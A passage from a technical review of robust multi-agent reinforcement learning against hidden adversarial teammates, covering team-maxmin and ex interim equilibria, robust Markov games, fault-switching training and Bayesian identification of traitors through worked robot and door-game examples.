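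Let x and y be the probabilities that the two defenders choose heads. The opponent picks whichever side gives the smaller chance of a match, so the team gets min(xy, (1 − x)(1 − y)). This is highest, at 1/4, when both defenders toss fair coins. But suppose both defenders always choose heads and the opponent chooses tails. The team earns 0, and neither defender can improve on that alone, because the other defender's heads never matches the opponent's tails. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it also meets Li and colleagues' condition, since when one defender always chooses heads, the other's worst-case payoff is 0 whatever it does.

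*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the solution that selects the 1/4. A team-maxmin equilibrium is a set of independent policies that gives the team its highest guaranteed payoff against one adversary. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), its value is unique and no Nash equilibrium gives the team more, though the worst can give it far less. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) notes that a team-maxmin equilibrium always exists and bounds its payoff relative to other solutions. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extended the existence result to infinite games, under conditions that include compact and convex strategy sets and a bounded payoff.

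A team would therefore prefer a team-maxmin equilibrium to an arbitrary Nash equilibrium, but it is much harder to find. According to *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025), an algorithm can find an approximate Nash equilibrium of an adversarial team game in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision required, but there is no comparably fast algorithm for the team-maxmin equilibrium. A training method that reaches an equilibrium may therefore not have found one the team would want.

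The penny game also shows that the order of commitment matters. When the defenders commit first and the opponent responds, the team can secure 1/4. If the opponent commits first, its best choice is a fair coin, and the defenders can then earn 1/2 by both choosing heads or both choosing tails. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that these two values are equal in a finite two-player game with opposed interests, but it does not apply to team games, as *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024) notes. The theorem requires any mixture of two available strategies to be available too. The defenders can play "both heads" or "both tails", but they cannot play an even mixture of the two, because their coins would have to land the same way.

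The gap can grow with the size of the team. If n defenders must all match the opponent, flipping independent coins guarantees them a value of only 1/2ⁿ, whereas an opponent that commits first still concedes 1/2. With five defenders, the two values are about 0.03 and 0.5. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) credits Schulman and Vazirani with a general analysis of how this gap depends on the number of players.

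Defenders can close the gap by correlating their actions. Farina describes a team that writes several joint plans before play and draws one at random, for example by using a shared clock to seed a random number generator. In the penny game, a shared coin that the opponent cannot see guarantees the team 1/2. But when the adversary is a hidden teammate, it may have the same clock and generator, so it can predict the defenders' choice and turn its penny the other way. The team then gets 0, less than it would get with independent coins. The defenders would need to keep their shared randomness secret from the traitor, but they do not know whom to exclude. In Li and colleagues' model, each agent randomises independently given its history, so there is no such shared coin.

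### When can a shared belief serve as the state?

In the BARDec-POMDP, each defender forms its own belief from its own history. One marine may distrust a comrade that another marine, facing another direction, still trusts. Neither knows what the other believes, which makes it harder to predict what the other will do. Control theorists have found conditions under which a belief shared by all players can serve as the state in a Markov equilibrium.

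In *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012) divide each player's information into a common part and a private part. Suppose two robots read the same radio log, but each has a camera whose images the other cannot see. Nayyar and colleagues replace each robot with a virtual player that reads only the log and issues a prescription, which specifies an action for everything the robot's camera might show. The virtual players have the same information, so they play a game of symmetric information. The state of this game is the belief, given the log, about the world and the robots' private information. The players can solve the game backwards from the last step by finding an equilibrium of a one-step Bayesian game for each possible belief.

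Nayyar and colleagues prove that finite games with a last step always have such a common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium if players may randomise. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) shows that, under similar assumptions, the equilibrium is also unique in games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, although these games may have other Nash equilibria.

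The proof requires that the shared belief not depend on the policies the players have followed. This holds, for example, if the players share all their observations and actions one step late, but it can fail with a longer delay. It also fails when adversaries are hidden, because a defender has to assume a policy for the adversary to interpret its partner's actions. Suppose a defender in the door game starts with a belief of 0.6 that its partner is an adversary, then sees the partner take A. If adversaries always take B, the partner must be loyal and the belief falls to 0. If adversaries take A one time in six, it falls only to 0.2.

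Nayyar and colleagues explain why the shared belief cannot serve as the state in such cases. If one player secretly changes its policy, the other player still updates its belief as if nothing had changed, so that belief is now mistaken. The player that deviated can track both the mistaken belief and the correct one, and its best response may depend on both. The shared belief therefore no longer contains everything that matters for a best response.

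A team without an adversary does not have this problem. Its members can agree on their policies in advance, and each can then work out the shared belief from the common information. Nayyar and colleagues show that dynamic programming finds the best joint policy in this case, which also rules out conventions like "both Lo". A possible traitor removes both advantages, because the defenders cannot be sure that everyone is following the agreed policies.

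Vasal and colleagues allow beliefs to depend on policies, so their model includes signalling, in which an action reveals something about the player's type. In their structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player acts on its own current type and on a shared belief about everyone's types. A backward pass finds equilibrium actions for every possible shared belief, and a forward pass updates that belief as the players act. The update rule also covers actions that no type should have taken. If types are fixed, such an action leaves the belief unchanged, so an adversary cannot use it to push the defenders into an arbitrary belief.

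Vasal and colleagues did not prove that the equations in the backward pass always have a solution. Vasal later proved this for games with a finite horizon, in the proof that keeps every action's probability above ε. For games without a last step, Vasal and colleagues give sufficient conditions but no general guarantee.

Vasal and colleagues' conditions are stricter than those of the BARDec-POMDP. All players must see all actions, whereas a marine sees only its surroundings. Types must also be independent across players. They are dependent if nature compromises at most one agent, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, because learning that robot 2 is the adversary clears robot 3. Independent hardware faults would satisfy this condition, but they would also allow several robots to fail in the same episode. Finally, the hidden state in Vasal and colleagues' model consists only of the players'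 types, and each player knows its own type. The BARDec-POMDP also has a physical state that agents see only in part, so a defender may be unable to tell whether a traitor or the slope stalled a cart.

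## How does it relate to earlier robust equilibria?

Researchers defined several robust equilibria before Li and colleagues introduced theirs, and others have followed. The definitions differ in what the players are uncertain about, whether anyone assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and what a policy can respond to during play.

| Approach | What is uncertain | Prior? | What the policy responds to |
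|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Markov games | Rewards and state transitions | No | The current state |
| Minimax training | Small shifts in other agents' actions | No | The current observation |
| Training on a mixture of adversaries | Which agents are adversarial | Yes | The history, if the policy has a memory |
| Adversarial team games | Only the known adversary's actions | Not needed | The current state |
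| Fault switching | Which agent fails at each step | No, but each fault has a price | The current observation |
| Fault-tolerant equilibria | Which players deviate, and how | No | Whatever the game lets players observe |
| Hidden-role games | Which players are traitors | Yes | The history, including messages |
| Ex interim equilibrium | Which agents are adversarial | Yes | The history and a belief computed from it |

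In the crate game, the box is worth 4 points and lifting is worth 10, or 0 if the teammate is an adversary. A Bayesian robot 1 therefore lifts as long as it puts the probability of an adversary below 0.6.

### Uncertain rewards and dynamics

Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced robust games in 2006. In these games, players meet only once and know only a set of possible payoffs, without probabilities. Each player judges a strategy by its worst payoff in the set. In equilibrium, no player can improve its worst case by changing only its own strategy. If robot 1 knows only that lifting may earn anything from 0 to 10, it judges lifting by the 0 and takes the box.

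*Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Guo, Curmei and colleagues, 2020) studies a stricter notion, the ex post equilibrium, whose strategies remain in equilibrium whichever payoffs in the set are the real ones. The crate game has no such equilibrium, because robot 1 should lift under some payoffs and take the box under others.

Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall extended the worst-case approach to games with many states in 2011, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, brought it into multi-agent learning. In their robust Markov perfect Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy πᵢ attains, in every state s,

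V̄ᵢ(s) = max over πᵢ(· | s) of min over (R̄ᵢ, P̄) of E[ R̄ᵢ(s, a) + γ V̄ᵢ(s′) ],

while the other agents keep to their equilibrium policies. R̄ᵢ and P̄ range over the rewards and transition probabilities that are possible in s, and s′ is the next state. Zhang and colleagues describe the minimum as the choice of an extra player, nature, that opposes each agent. They prove that the equilibrium exists if the states and actions are finite and the uncertainty sets are compact. There is no average over models, as there is over types in the BARDec-POMDP, so an unlikely model counts as much as a likely one.

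One could treat a traitor as one more source of uncertainty in the transitions. But the usual uncertainty sets are rectangular, meaning that nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and joint action. On the ramp, nature could have robot 2 brake at the first metre and robot 3 at the second. A set wide enough to cover every possible traitor therefore also covers cases where the traitor changes at each step, so the team prepares for more disruption than one traitor can cause.

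Distributionally robust Markov games restrict nature to models within a fixed radius of a nominal one, usually a simulator. A common measure of distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. If the simulator gives lifting a 0.9 chance of success and the radius is 0.2, nature can lower the chance to 0.7, so lifting is worth 7. Robot 1 prefers the box only if the radius exceeds 0.5.

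*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines three equilibria for such games. In a robust Nash equilibrium, the agents act independently and none can raise its worst-case value by deviating alone. In a robust coarse correlated equilibrium, a common source may recommend actions, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore its recommendations. In a robust correlated equilibrium, no agent gains even by switching actions after seeing its recommendation. If the true dynamics lie in the set and everyone follows the equilibrium, each agent earns at least its worst-case value.

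The size of the set can work much like a prior. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) describes a variant by Jiao and Li in which nature chooses the next state with weight θ and the nominal model determines it with weight 1 − θ. The worst-case value of the next state is then (1 − θ) times its nominal average plus θ times the lowest value of any state. If the nominal robot 2 always lifts and θ is 0.3, lifting is worth 7, the same as when the prior probability of an adversary is 0.3.

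The two models differ once there is a second crate. With hidden types, a drop shows that robot 2 is an adversary, so robot 1 can lift the first crate and switch to the box if robot 2 drops it. Without discounting, the team then earns 20 points with a loyal robot 2. An adversary does best by dropping the first crate, which leaves the team with 4, so the team averages 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 4 = 15.2. If nature instead chooses again for each crate, a drop carries no information about the next attempt, and robot 1 would lift both times. That policy would average only 14 if robot 2's type were in fact fixed.

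The Bayesian model gains from evidence in this way but gives up the guarantee that the box provides.

Worst-case reasoning also complicates equilibrium because each player may plan for a different environment. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and player 1 gains one point and player 2 loses one if it lands heads. Player 1 plans for 0.4 and player 2 for 0.6, so their worst-case values are 0.4 and −0.6, which do not add up to zero even though their payoffs do. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, point out that this breaks the usual minimax argument even in discounted games with opposed interests. They also construct a three-state game that has no stationary robust Nash equilibrium under long-run average reward. Teammates with identical rewards and identical uncertainty sets avoid this conflict because they plan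 for the same environment.

According to Wang, computing a robust Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even for two players with opposed interests and uncertain rewards. Recent work therefore often aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium. Wang's algorithm finds an approximate one, and the number of simulator samples it needs depends on the size of the largest action set of any single agent, while earlier guarantees for the same model depend on the number of joint actions. With ten agents and five actions each, the largest action set has 5 actions, while there are almost 10 million joint actions. However, Wang's bound grows faster than the earlier ones with the length of the episode and the precision required.

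*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) obtains a similar saving for very large state spaces. Its uncertainty set surrounds the average effect of the other agents' actions instead of the effect of each joint action, which can change the worst-case value. In an example from Wang, two equally likely joint actions lead to states worth 0 and 1, and nature may shift up to half of the probability. If nature perturbs each joint action separately, the worst-case values are 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. If it perturbs the even mixture, it can move all the probability to the state worth 0, so the worst-case value is 0.

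Coarse correlated equilibria are less suited to a team with a hidden traitor, because they may rely on shared recommendations that the traitor would also receive.

### Did earlier defences seek an ex ante equilibrium?

Li and colleagues interpret earlier methods for adversarial teammates as special cases of their model. They argue that these methods seek an ex ante equilibrium, because the agents ignore evidence about who is adversarial. According to them, two minimax methods, M3DDPG and *ROMAX* (2021), assume that every agent is an adversary (a type vector of all ones). They consider this too conservative, since an attacker is unlikely to control the whole team.

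M3DDPG comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*. It extends MADDPG, an actor-critic method whose critic sees every agent's action. Each agent i learns to maximise its return on the assumption that all the others choose the actions that are worst for it. Computing that minimum exactly is too expensive when actions are continuous, so the algorithm shifts each other agent's action aⱼ one small step against the critic's gradient:

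aⱼ* = aⱼ − α · ∂Qᵢ/∂aⱼ, for every j ≠ i.

Agent i's critic and actor learn from the shifted actions, but the agents carry out the unshifted ones. With α = 0, the method reduces to MADDPG. Li, Wu and colleagues chose α from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and they rescaled the gradient to limit the shifts.

In M3DDPG, agent i keeps control of its own action, so with three agents the matching type vector is (0, 1, 1) for agent 1 and (1, 0, 1) for agent 2. A vector of all ones does not describe this procedure, because the adversary would then control every action, all cooperative policies would earn the same return, and there would be nothing to learn.

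A single prior can still produce both vectors. If nature always picks exactly one agent at random to stay loyal, that agent knows that all its teammates are adversaries. For a team with a shared reward, M3DDPG's full minimax objective therefore fits an ex ante equilibrium with that prior.

The small steps are harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' reading, because an adversary in the BARDec-POMDP may take any action, whereas M3DDPG trains against teammates whose actions stay close to what they would have done anyway. Suppose robot 2 can lift with any effort from 0 to 1, a loyal robot 2 uses effort 1, and lifting together earns 10 times that effort. If training lowers the effort by 0.1, lifting is still worth 9, so robot 1 lifts, and the team gets nothing if robot 2 is a real traitor and lets go. Robot 1 would take the box only if training lowered the effort by more than 0.6.

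The StarCraft example at the start of the report fits this account. The squads that learned with MADDPG and M3DDPG followed a compromised marine away from the fight. This looks more like misplaced trust than excessive caution, because an overcautious squad should keep its distance from a marine that behaves strangely. The evidence is inconclusive, since the other squads learned with MAPPO or its variants and the difference may come from the underlying algorithm.

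Li, Wu and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four games with a declared opponent, such as a fast prey that three slower predators try to catch. They did not design it to deal with traitors. When they retrained the opponent to do as much harm as possible, M3DDPG agents held up better than MADDPG agents in all four games. They write that ideally only competitors' actions should need perturbing, although smaller perturbations to collaborators' actions also helped. They also warn that the method explores only nearby worst cases and may fail against opponents that behave very differently. *ROMAX* follows the same minimax approach but uses a convex relaxation to certify robustness.

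Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, limit the imagined adversary more smoothly. Each agent plans for an adversary that can change the distribution of the other players' actions but pays a penalty for moving away from their current policies. With one standard penalty, an action with random payoff u is worth

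−(1/τ) · log E[exp(−τu)].

This value approaches the average payoff as τ falls to 0 and the worst payoff as τ grows. If robot 2 lifts with probability 0.7, lifting is worth almost 7 when τ is tiny and about 5.8 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.3 it is worth about 3.6, and robot 1 switches to the box. The agents also choose better actions more often, but don't always choose the best one, so equilibrium policies change smoothly with the estimated payoffs, while a Nash equilibrium can jump after a tiny change in them.

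The ex ante label fits methods that train on a mixture of loyal and adversarial teammates better than it fits M3DDPG. Li and colleagues count work by Phan and colleagues (2020, 2021) and Nisioti and colleagues (2021) as ex ante because it treats every agent as a possible adversary. Their own ex ante baseline, EAR-MAPPO, is their method without the step of estimating teammates' types.

Even with a fixed mixture, agents may use evidence if their policies have memory. In the two-crate game, a policy that takes the history as input can learn to take the box after a drop because this raises the average return. It reaches 15.2 without computing a belief. If EAR-MAPPO's policies also have memory, they could use the same evidence as the policies in Li and colleagues' method, so comparing the two methods tests whether an explicit belief makes learning easier.

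Another line of work leaves agents in control of their actions but lets an adversary falsify what they observe (Han and colleagues, 2022; He and colleagues, 2023). Li and colleagues tested RMAAC, the algorithm from He and colleagues, and found that it withstood false observations but not adversarial actions. EIR-MAPPO, their own algorithm for the ex interim equilibrium, withstood both, although it had trained only against adversarial actions. They explain that false observations harm the team only through the actions they cause. An adversary in control of an agent can copy anything the deceived agent would have done, provided it has as much information as the deceiver. But a deceiver cannot always cause the actions that an adversary in control could take, because a small falsification may not be enough to make a robot let go of a crate.

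### When everyone knows the adversary

In an adversarial team Markov game, every player knows who the adversary is. In BARDec-POMDP terms, the prior assigns probability 1 to a single type vector. The defenders therefore need no beliefs about types, and if they observe the state, they can base their policies on it alone. Because this setting is simpler, researchers have also been able to prove more about the convergence of learning.

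The model suits a team that has already identified a faulty robot. A designer who does not know which robot will fail could solve one such game for each possibility, but the defenders would still have to work out which solution to use.

### Faults that move between agents

Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, do away with the fixed traitor. Their framework, MARTA, adds two players to a team of N agents during training. In each state, a Switcher either leaves the team alone or picks one agent to malfunction. An Adversary then supplies that agent's action, either at random or from a policy that it has learned in order to do the most harm. The Switcher pays a cost c for each malfunction and maximises

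−E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + c · 1{malfunction at step t} ) ].

A higher cost c makes the Switcher save its malfunctions for the states where they do the most damage. In a traffic game, it concentrated them at intersections and at entry and exit points. As c approaches zero, the Switcher can attack everywhere, and the agents become as cautious as they would under ordinary worst-case training. A variant, MARTA-B, replaces the cost with a fixed budget of malfunctions and adds the number remaining to the state.

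In the crate game, suppose only robot 2 can malfunction. A drop loses the team 10 points, so if c is below 10, the Switcher causes one whenever robot 1 lifts, and robot 1 should take the box instead. If c is above 10, robot 1 can lift safely. The cost c rules out faults based on how much damage they do, whereas a Bayesian prior also accounts for how likely they are. With c below 10, robot 1 would give up the crate even if real drops happened once in a million lifts.

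Under standard assumptions, Mguni and colleagues prove that the game has a unique minimax value (Theorem 3.1). For every state s,

v*(s) = min over g of max over π of v(s | π, g) = max over π of min over g of v(s | π, g),

where g is the Switcher's policy, π is the agents' joint policy and v is the team's value. They assume throughout that the Adversary plays a best response. Their proof shows that the game's Bellman operator, which updates every value estimate by looking one step ahead, is a contraction. Each application brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution, which is v*.

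Surprisingly, the order of commitment does not matter here, although it did in the penny game. This may be because the Switcher that Mguni and colleagues describe observes the agents' proposed actions before it chooses. Randomising does not help the team against such an opponent, so it makes no difference that the team cannot coordinate its random choices.

In their formulas, however, the Switcher's decision depends only on the state, and on that reading the equality can fail. Suppose robots 1 and 2 must independently choose the same one of two bridges, robots 3 and 4 each hold up one bridge, and only robot 3 or 4 can fail. If the team commits first, the best success rate it can guarantee is 1/4, which robots 1 and 2 achieve by tossing independent coins. If the Switcher commits first, its best strategy is to pick robot 3 or 4 with equal probability, and robots 1 and 2 can then succeed half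 the time by both taking the left bridge. If robots 1 and 2 can fail too, the gap is smaller but still there.

A policy that attains v* is also a Markov perfect equilibrium (Proposition 3.2), so no agent can raise the team's reward by changing its own response to the malfunctions. The name fits better here than in the BARDec-POMDP because the Switcher chooses afresh in each state. Past failures therefore give no information about the next one, and agents that see the state don't need to know the history. The maximum in Theorem 3.1 is over joint policies, which excludes conventions such as both players choosing Lo that Li and colleagues' definition allows.

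Q-learning converges to the correct table of values with probability 1 (Theorem 3.3). The table has one value for each combination of state, joint action and Switcher decision. Each update moves one entry toward the smaller of two quantities: the value if the Switcher intervenes now, and the immediate reward plus γ times the best value in the next state.

Theorem 3.4 extends this result to values that are linear in a fixed set of features. The remaining error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error those features allow, or about 2.3 times for γ = 0.9. Mguni and colleagues note that the guarantees do not extend directly to the deep networks in their experiments.

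Those experiments added MARTA to QMIX, which learns a team value by combining a separate estimate from each agent. With malfunctions present, this raised the final return by 11.1% in the traffic game, 21.4% in a pursuit game and 44.6% in a food-gathering game. In StarCraft, the return rose by 114.9% on a map with three marines but by only 9.3% on a map with eight. The largest gain, 116.7%, came on the three-marine map from adding MARTA to VDN, another method that combines individual values. These figures are averages over three training runs and compare MARTA with base methods that had no defence. In the pursuit game, a learned Switcher also produced better policies than one that caused malfunctions at random.

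MARTA and EIR-MAPPO performed about equally well when the same agent was liable to fail in training and testing. When any agent could fail at any step of a test, MARTA did better in all four environments. Both results are what the models' assumptions would predict. EIR-MAPPO trains for a type that lasts the whole episode, so when a fault moves to another agent, evidence about the last one to fail may lead the policy to treat the wrong agent as faulty.

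The comparison is less informative about a traitor that cooperates until betrayal benefits it. Mguni and colleagues address malfunctions without strategic intent, such as stuck actuators, and describe deliberate deception as a different problem. The main advantage of the Bayesian model is that agents can come to suspect a persistent traitor from its past behaviour, which a policy that keeps no record of that behaviour does not allow.

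### Hidden traitors without learning

Economists and computer scientists had already studied unidentified deviators without assigning them probabilities. In Kfir Eliaz's fault-tolerant equilibrium (2002), each player's strategy must be a best response no matter which k other players are faulty or what they do, as long as the rest follow the equilibrium.

The (k,t)-robust equilibrium of Abraham and colleagues (2006) adds protection against coalitions. If up to k players deviate together, none of them can gain, even if up to t others behave arbitrarily. Those t players also cannot harm anyone who follows the equilibrium. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1, t = 0.

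Many games have no equilibrium this strong. In the crate game with k = 1, no strategy is best for robot 1 both when robot 2 lifts and when it lets go. Lifting also fails Abraham and colleagues' condition of protection against arbitrary behaviour, because robot 1's payoff falls from 10 to 0 if robot 2 lets go. A squad whose members depend on one another will usually fail this condition for the same reason.

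A solution to the Bayesian model can trade a loss in one case for a gain in another, so solutions exist in many more games, but weighing the cases requires probabilities. Sun and Wang need neither a prior nor such strict conditions, because they measure a learner's regret against the best return it could have guaranteed.

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, keep the prior. They study games like Mafia, in which a chance move divides the players into an uninformed majority and a minority that knows everyone's role. They split each player i into two personalities, i⁺ for when the player is loyal and i⁻ for when it is a traitor. The other players see player i's actions but not which personality took them.

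After the split, every personality belongs to a fixed team, and a hidden-role equilibrium is a team-maxmin equilibrium of the new game. In the version with coordinated traitors, one extra player controls all of them, much like the additional player in Kazari and Dán's reformulation. Carminati and colleagues reject Nash equilibrium because it allows poor conventions like the one in the Hi-Lo game.

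They also explain why the loyal players must commit first. If the traitors had to fix their strategy in advance, the loyal players could start by exchanging a passphrase that the traitors did not know, and the roles would no longer be hidden.

Messages can help the loyal side even when the traitors know its strategy. In Carminati and colleagues' version of the penny game, one of n players is randomly made the traitor, and the loyal side wins if all n pennies match. Without communication, it wins with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Knowing the traitor's identity would not improve this, because the loyal players would still have to toss independent coins. If each pair of players has a private channel, the probability rises to 1/(n + 1), because the loyal players can guess who the traitor is and agree on a side without telling that player. With five players, the probability rises from about 0.06 to 0.17.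 If the loyal players knew for certain who the traitor was, they could secretly share one coin toss and win with probability 0.5.

Carminati and colleagues define the price of hidden roles as the ratio of the value with public roles to the value with hidden roles. In the worst case this ratio is 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely role assignment, because the loyal side may have to guess the assignment and win only if the guess is right. If exactly one of ten players is a traitor, and each is equally likely to be, the ratio can reach 10. It can reach only 2 under the prior that Li and colleagues used in their experiments, which gives a probability of 0.5 that the whole team is loyal.

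Carminati and colleagues can compute the exact value in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, the traitors are a coordinated minority and the players have private channels. The loyal players use cryptographic protocols to imitate a trusted mediator, which collects reports and recommends an action to every player, traitors included. Without private channels, the problem is NP-hard. Carminati and colleagues solved the board game Avalon exactly for five and six players, after reducing a game tree of about 10⁵⁶ nodes to 10⁸ or fewer.

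This method would not work for the StarCraft marines, because their model includes no messages and their game is far too large to write out as a tree. Li and colleagues can train policies for games of that size, but they give up exact optimality and the benefits of private communication. A team of robots with secure radios could do better by exchanging messages than by relying only on what each robot observes.

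## Can the defenders learn who the adversary is?

Without private messages, a defender can judge its teammates only by what it sees them do. Suppose robots 1 and 2 play the door game over and over. A loyal robot 2 now takes door B by mistake 10% of the time, an adversary takes B 50% of the time, and the defender starts with a belief of 0.25 that robot 2 is an adversary. If robot 2 takes B, Bayes' rule raises that belief to

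0.25 × 0.5 / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.625.

A second B raises it to about 0.89. If robot 2 takes A in the first round instead, the belief falls to about 0.16.

Over many rounds, odds are easier to follow than probabilities. The odds that robot 2 is an adversary start at 1 to 3. Each time it takes door B, the odds are multiplied by 5 (0.5 divided by 0.1), and each time it takes door A, they are multiplied by 5/9 (0.5 divided by 0.9). In 20 rounds, an adversary typically takes each door ten times, which multiplies the odds by about 27,000. A loyal robot typically takes B twice, which divides them by about 1,600. In both cases, the defender ends up almost certain whether robot 2 is an adversary.

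Learning is fast here because the two types behave very differently. When robot 2 is an adversary, each round raises the log odds that it is one by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two types' behaviour, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence in this example is 0.51, so the belief rises from 0.25 to 0.95 in about 8 rounds. If the adversary took B only 12% of the time, the divergence would be 0.0021, and the same increase would take about 1,900 rounds, even for a defender that knew both rates exactly.

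### A guarantee in the limit

Li and colleagues use this kind of learning to compare their two equilibria. In Proposition 2.3, they assume a finite type space and a prior that gives every type a positive probability. As time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy then weakly dominates the ex ante policy under the worst-case adversary, meaning that its value is at least as high whatever the true type vector θ is.

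The proof has two steps. By the consistency of Bayes' rule, the posterior converges to the true θ. The ex interim agents are then maximising V_θ itself, and no other policy can earn more than the maximum, so for every θ and s

V_θ(s) under the ex interim policy ≥ V_θ(s) under the ex ante policy.

The ex ante policy is best on average over the type vectors, but may not be best for any one of them. Li and colleagues note that their result does not compare the ex interim value with the value ex ante agents expect under their prior, which can be higher. In the original door game, where a loyal robot 2 always takes A, an ex ante defender that gives robot 2 a 0.25 chance of being an adversary expects 0.75, but earns nothing if robot 2 is one. A defender that has identified the adversary earns 0.5.

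Before the limit, the ranking can reverse. If a loyal robot 2 takes B by mistake in the first round, the defender's belief that robot 2 is adversarial jumps to 0.625. A defender that guards against the worst case then tosses its coin and matches its loyal partner half the time, whereas an ex ante defender would have kept taking A and matched its partner 90% of the time.

The proposition states two conditions, both easy to meet. The prior must give the true type a nonzero probability, because Bayes' rule can never raise a prior of zero. The type space must be finite, because Bayesian updating can converge to the wrong answer when there are infinitely many possibilities. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman's 1986 paper, which Li and colleagues cite for consistency, is best known for examples of this failure.

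Applying Bayes' rule also requires knowing the teammates' policies. Li and colleagues note that these are unavailable after deployment, so they train a neural network to estimate the belief. A wrong assumption about the adversary's policy can lead the defender to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the defender in the first example assumes that adversaries take B half the time, but the real one takes B only 20% of the time. The defender treats each A as evidence of loyalty, and the adversary takes B too rarely to outweigh that evidence, so the defender becomes increasingly certain that the adversary is loyal. This happens whenever the adversary takes B less than about 27% of the time.

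The second step of the proof assumes that agents who know the types earn the highest possible team value. However, an ex interim equilibrium can yield less, as when both players choose Lo in the Hi-Lo game. An ex ante pair that plays Hi then earns more. The inequality holds if the ex interim team plays its best equilibrium, but not for every ex interim equilibrium.

Finally, the types must behave distinguishably. Neither the proposition nor its proof states this condition, and an adversary has good reason to break it.

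### An adversary that waits

Suppose the robots play the original door game twice. A match is worth 1 in the first round and 10 in the second, and the defender again starts with a belief of 0.25 that robot 2 is an adversary. The defender chooses A as long as that belief is below 1/2.

An adversary that takes B in the first round lowers the team's score by 1 point but reveals itself. The defender then tosses a coin in the second round and earns 5 on average. If the adversary takes A first, it concedes 1 point, but the defender's belief stays at 0.25 because a loyal robot would have done the same. In the second round the defender takes A again and the adversary takes B, so the team earns 1 point instead of 5.

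This is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. After an A in the first round, the defender expects 7.5 from taking A again and 2.5 from taking B, so A is optimal given its belief. Neither type takes B in the first round, so if robot 2 does take B, the defender is free to conclude that it is an adversary, and both robots then choose between A and B by coin toss. Given that response, the adversary prefers to wait. If a loyal robot 2 always takes A, no defender policy can average more than 8.5 against an adversary that best-responds to that policy, and this one achieves 8.5.

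The defender's belief therefore doesn't change until it is too late to matter, and the argument for dominance fails at its first step. The ex interim defender still does slightly better than an ex ante one. A defender that ignores evidence takes A in both rounds, so the adversary can take B twice and leave the team with nothing. Against a defender that would notice, the adversary has to cooperate in the first round. This deterrence raises the team's average from 8.25 to 8.5, even though the defender never identifies the adversary.

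The adversary benefits from waiting only if it gives up less than it gains. In this game, that happens when the first stake is less than half the second. With equal stakes, the adversary would take B at once and the defender would learn its type after one round.

An adversary can also imitate a loyal teammate only some of the time. Suppose the prior belief is 0.6. If the adversary always waited, the defender would toss its coin in the second round, and the adversary would do better to strike at once. But if it always struck at once, an A would prove robot 2 loyal, and waiting would be better. In equilibrium, the adversary waits with probability 2/3. An A then lowers the defender's belief from 0.6 to 0.5, and the defender takes A with probability 0.6 in the second round. Good behaviour is therefore only weak evidence of loyalty, because adversaries often behave well too.

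Economists know this pattern from models of reputation. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published models of a firm that fights early competitors so that later ones will think it is the kind of firm that always fights. As fewer competitors remain, the firm has less to gain from its reputation and begins to give in sometimes. Joel Sobel's 1985 model of credibility is closer to the case of a hidden traitor. An adviser may be a friend or an enemy, and the enemy gives honest advice until the stakes are high enough to make a lie worthwhile.

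### Correct predictions without a name

Other results concern predicting future play, which is a weaker goal than identifying the adversary. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two forecasters' predictions of the future merge as they see more data, provided that neither rules out anything the other considers possible. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) applied the idea to repeated games. As Albrecht and colleagues summarise the result, a player's predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate if it gives positive probability to every event that truly has positive probability. Albrecht and colleagues extended this to games with many states by treating the environment as another player, whose moves are the state transitions.

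They also show that an agent can predict a teammate's moves accurately without knowing its type. In their example, a teammate answers cooperation with cooperation. After a defection, it switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 if it is the first type and 0.5 if it is the second. If the two types start out equally likely and the teammate switches after the first defection, the agent's belief in the second type rises to 0.83 and stays there, because both types now defect in every round. The agent still predicts every later move correctly.

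This standard is more useful to the defenders than the one in Proposition 2.3, because they don't need to tell an adversary from a loyal teammate if the two would behave identically from now on. A version of the dominance argument still holds, since a policy that is optimal against correct predictions of a teammate's behavior is also optimal against the behavior itself. Three limits remain.

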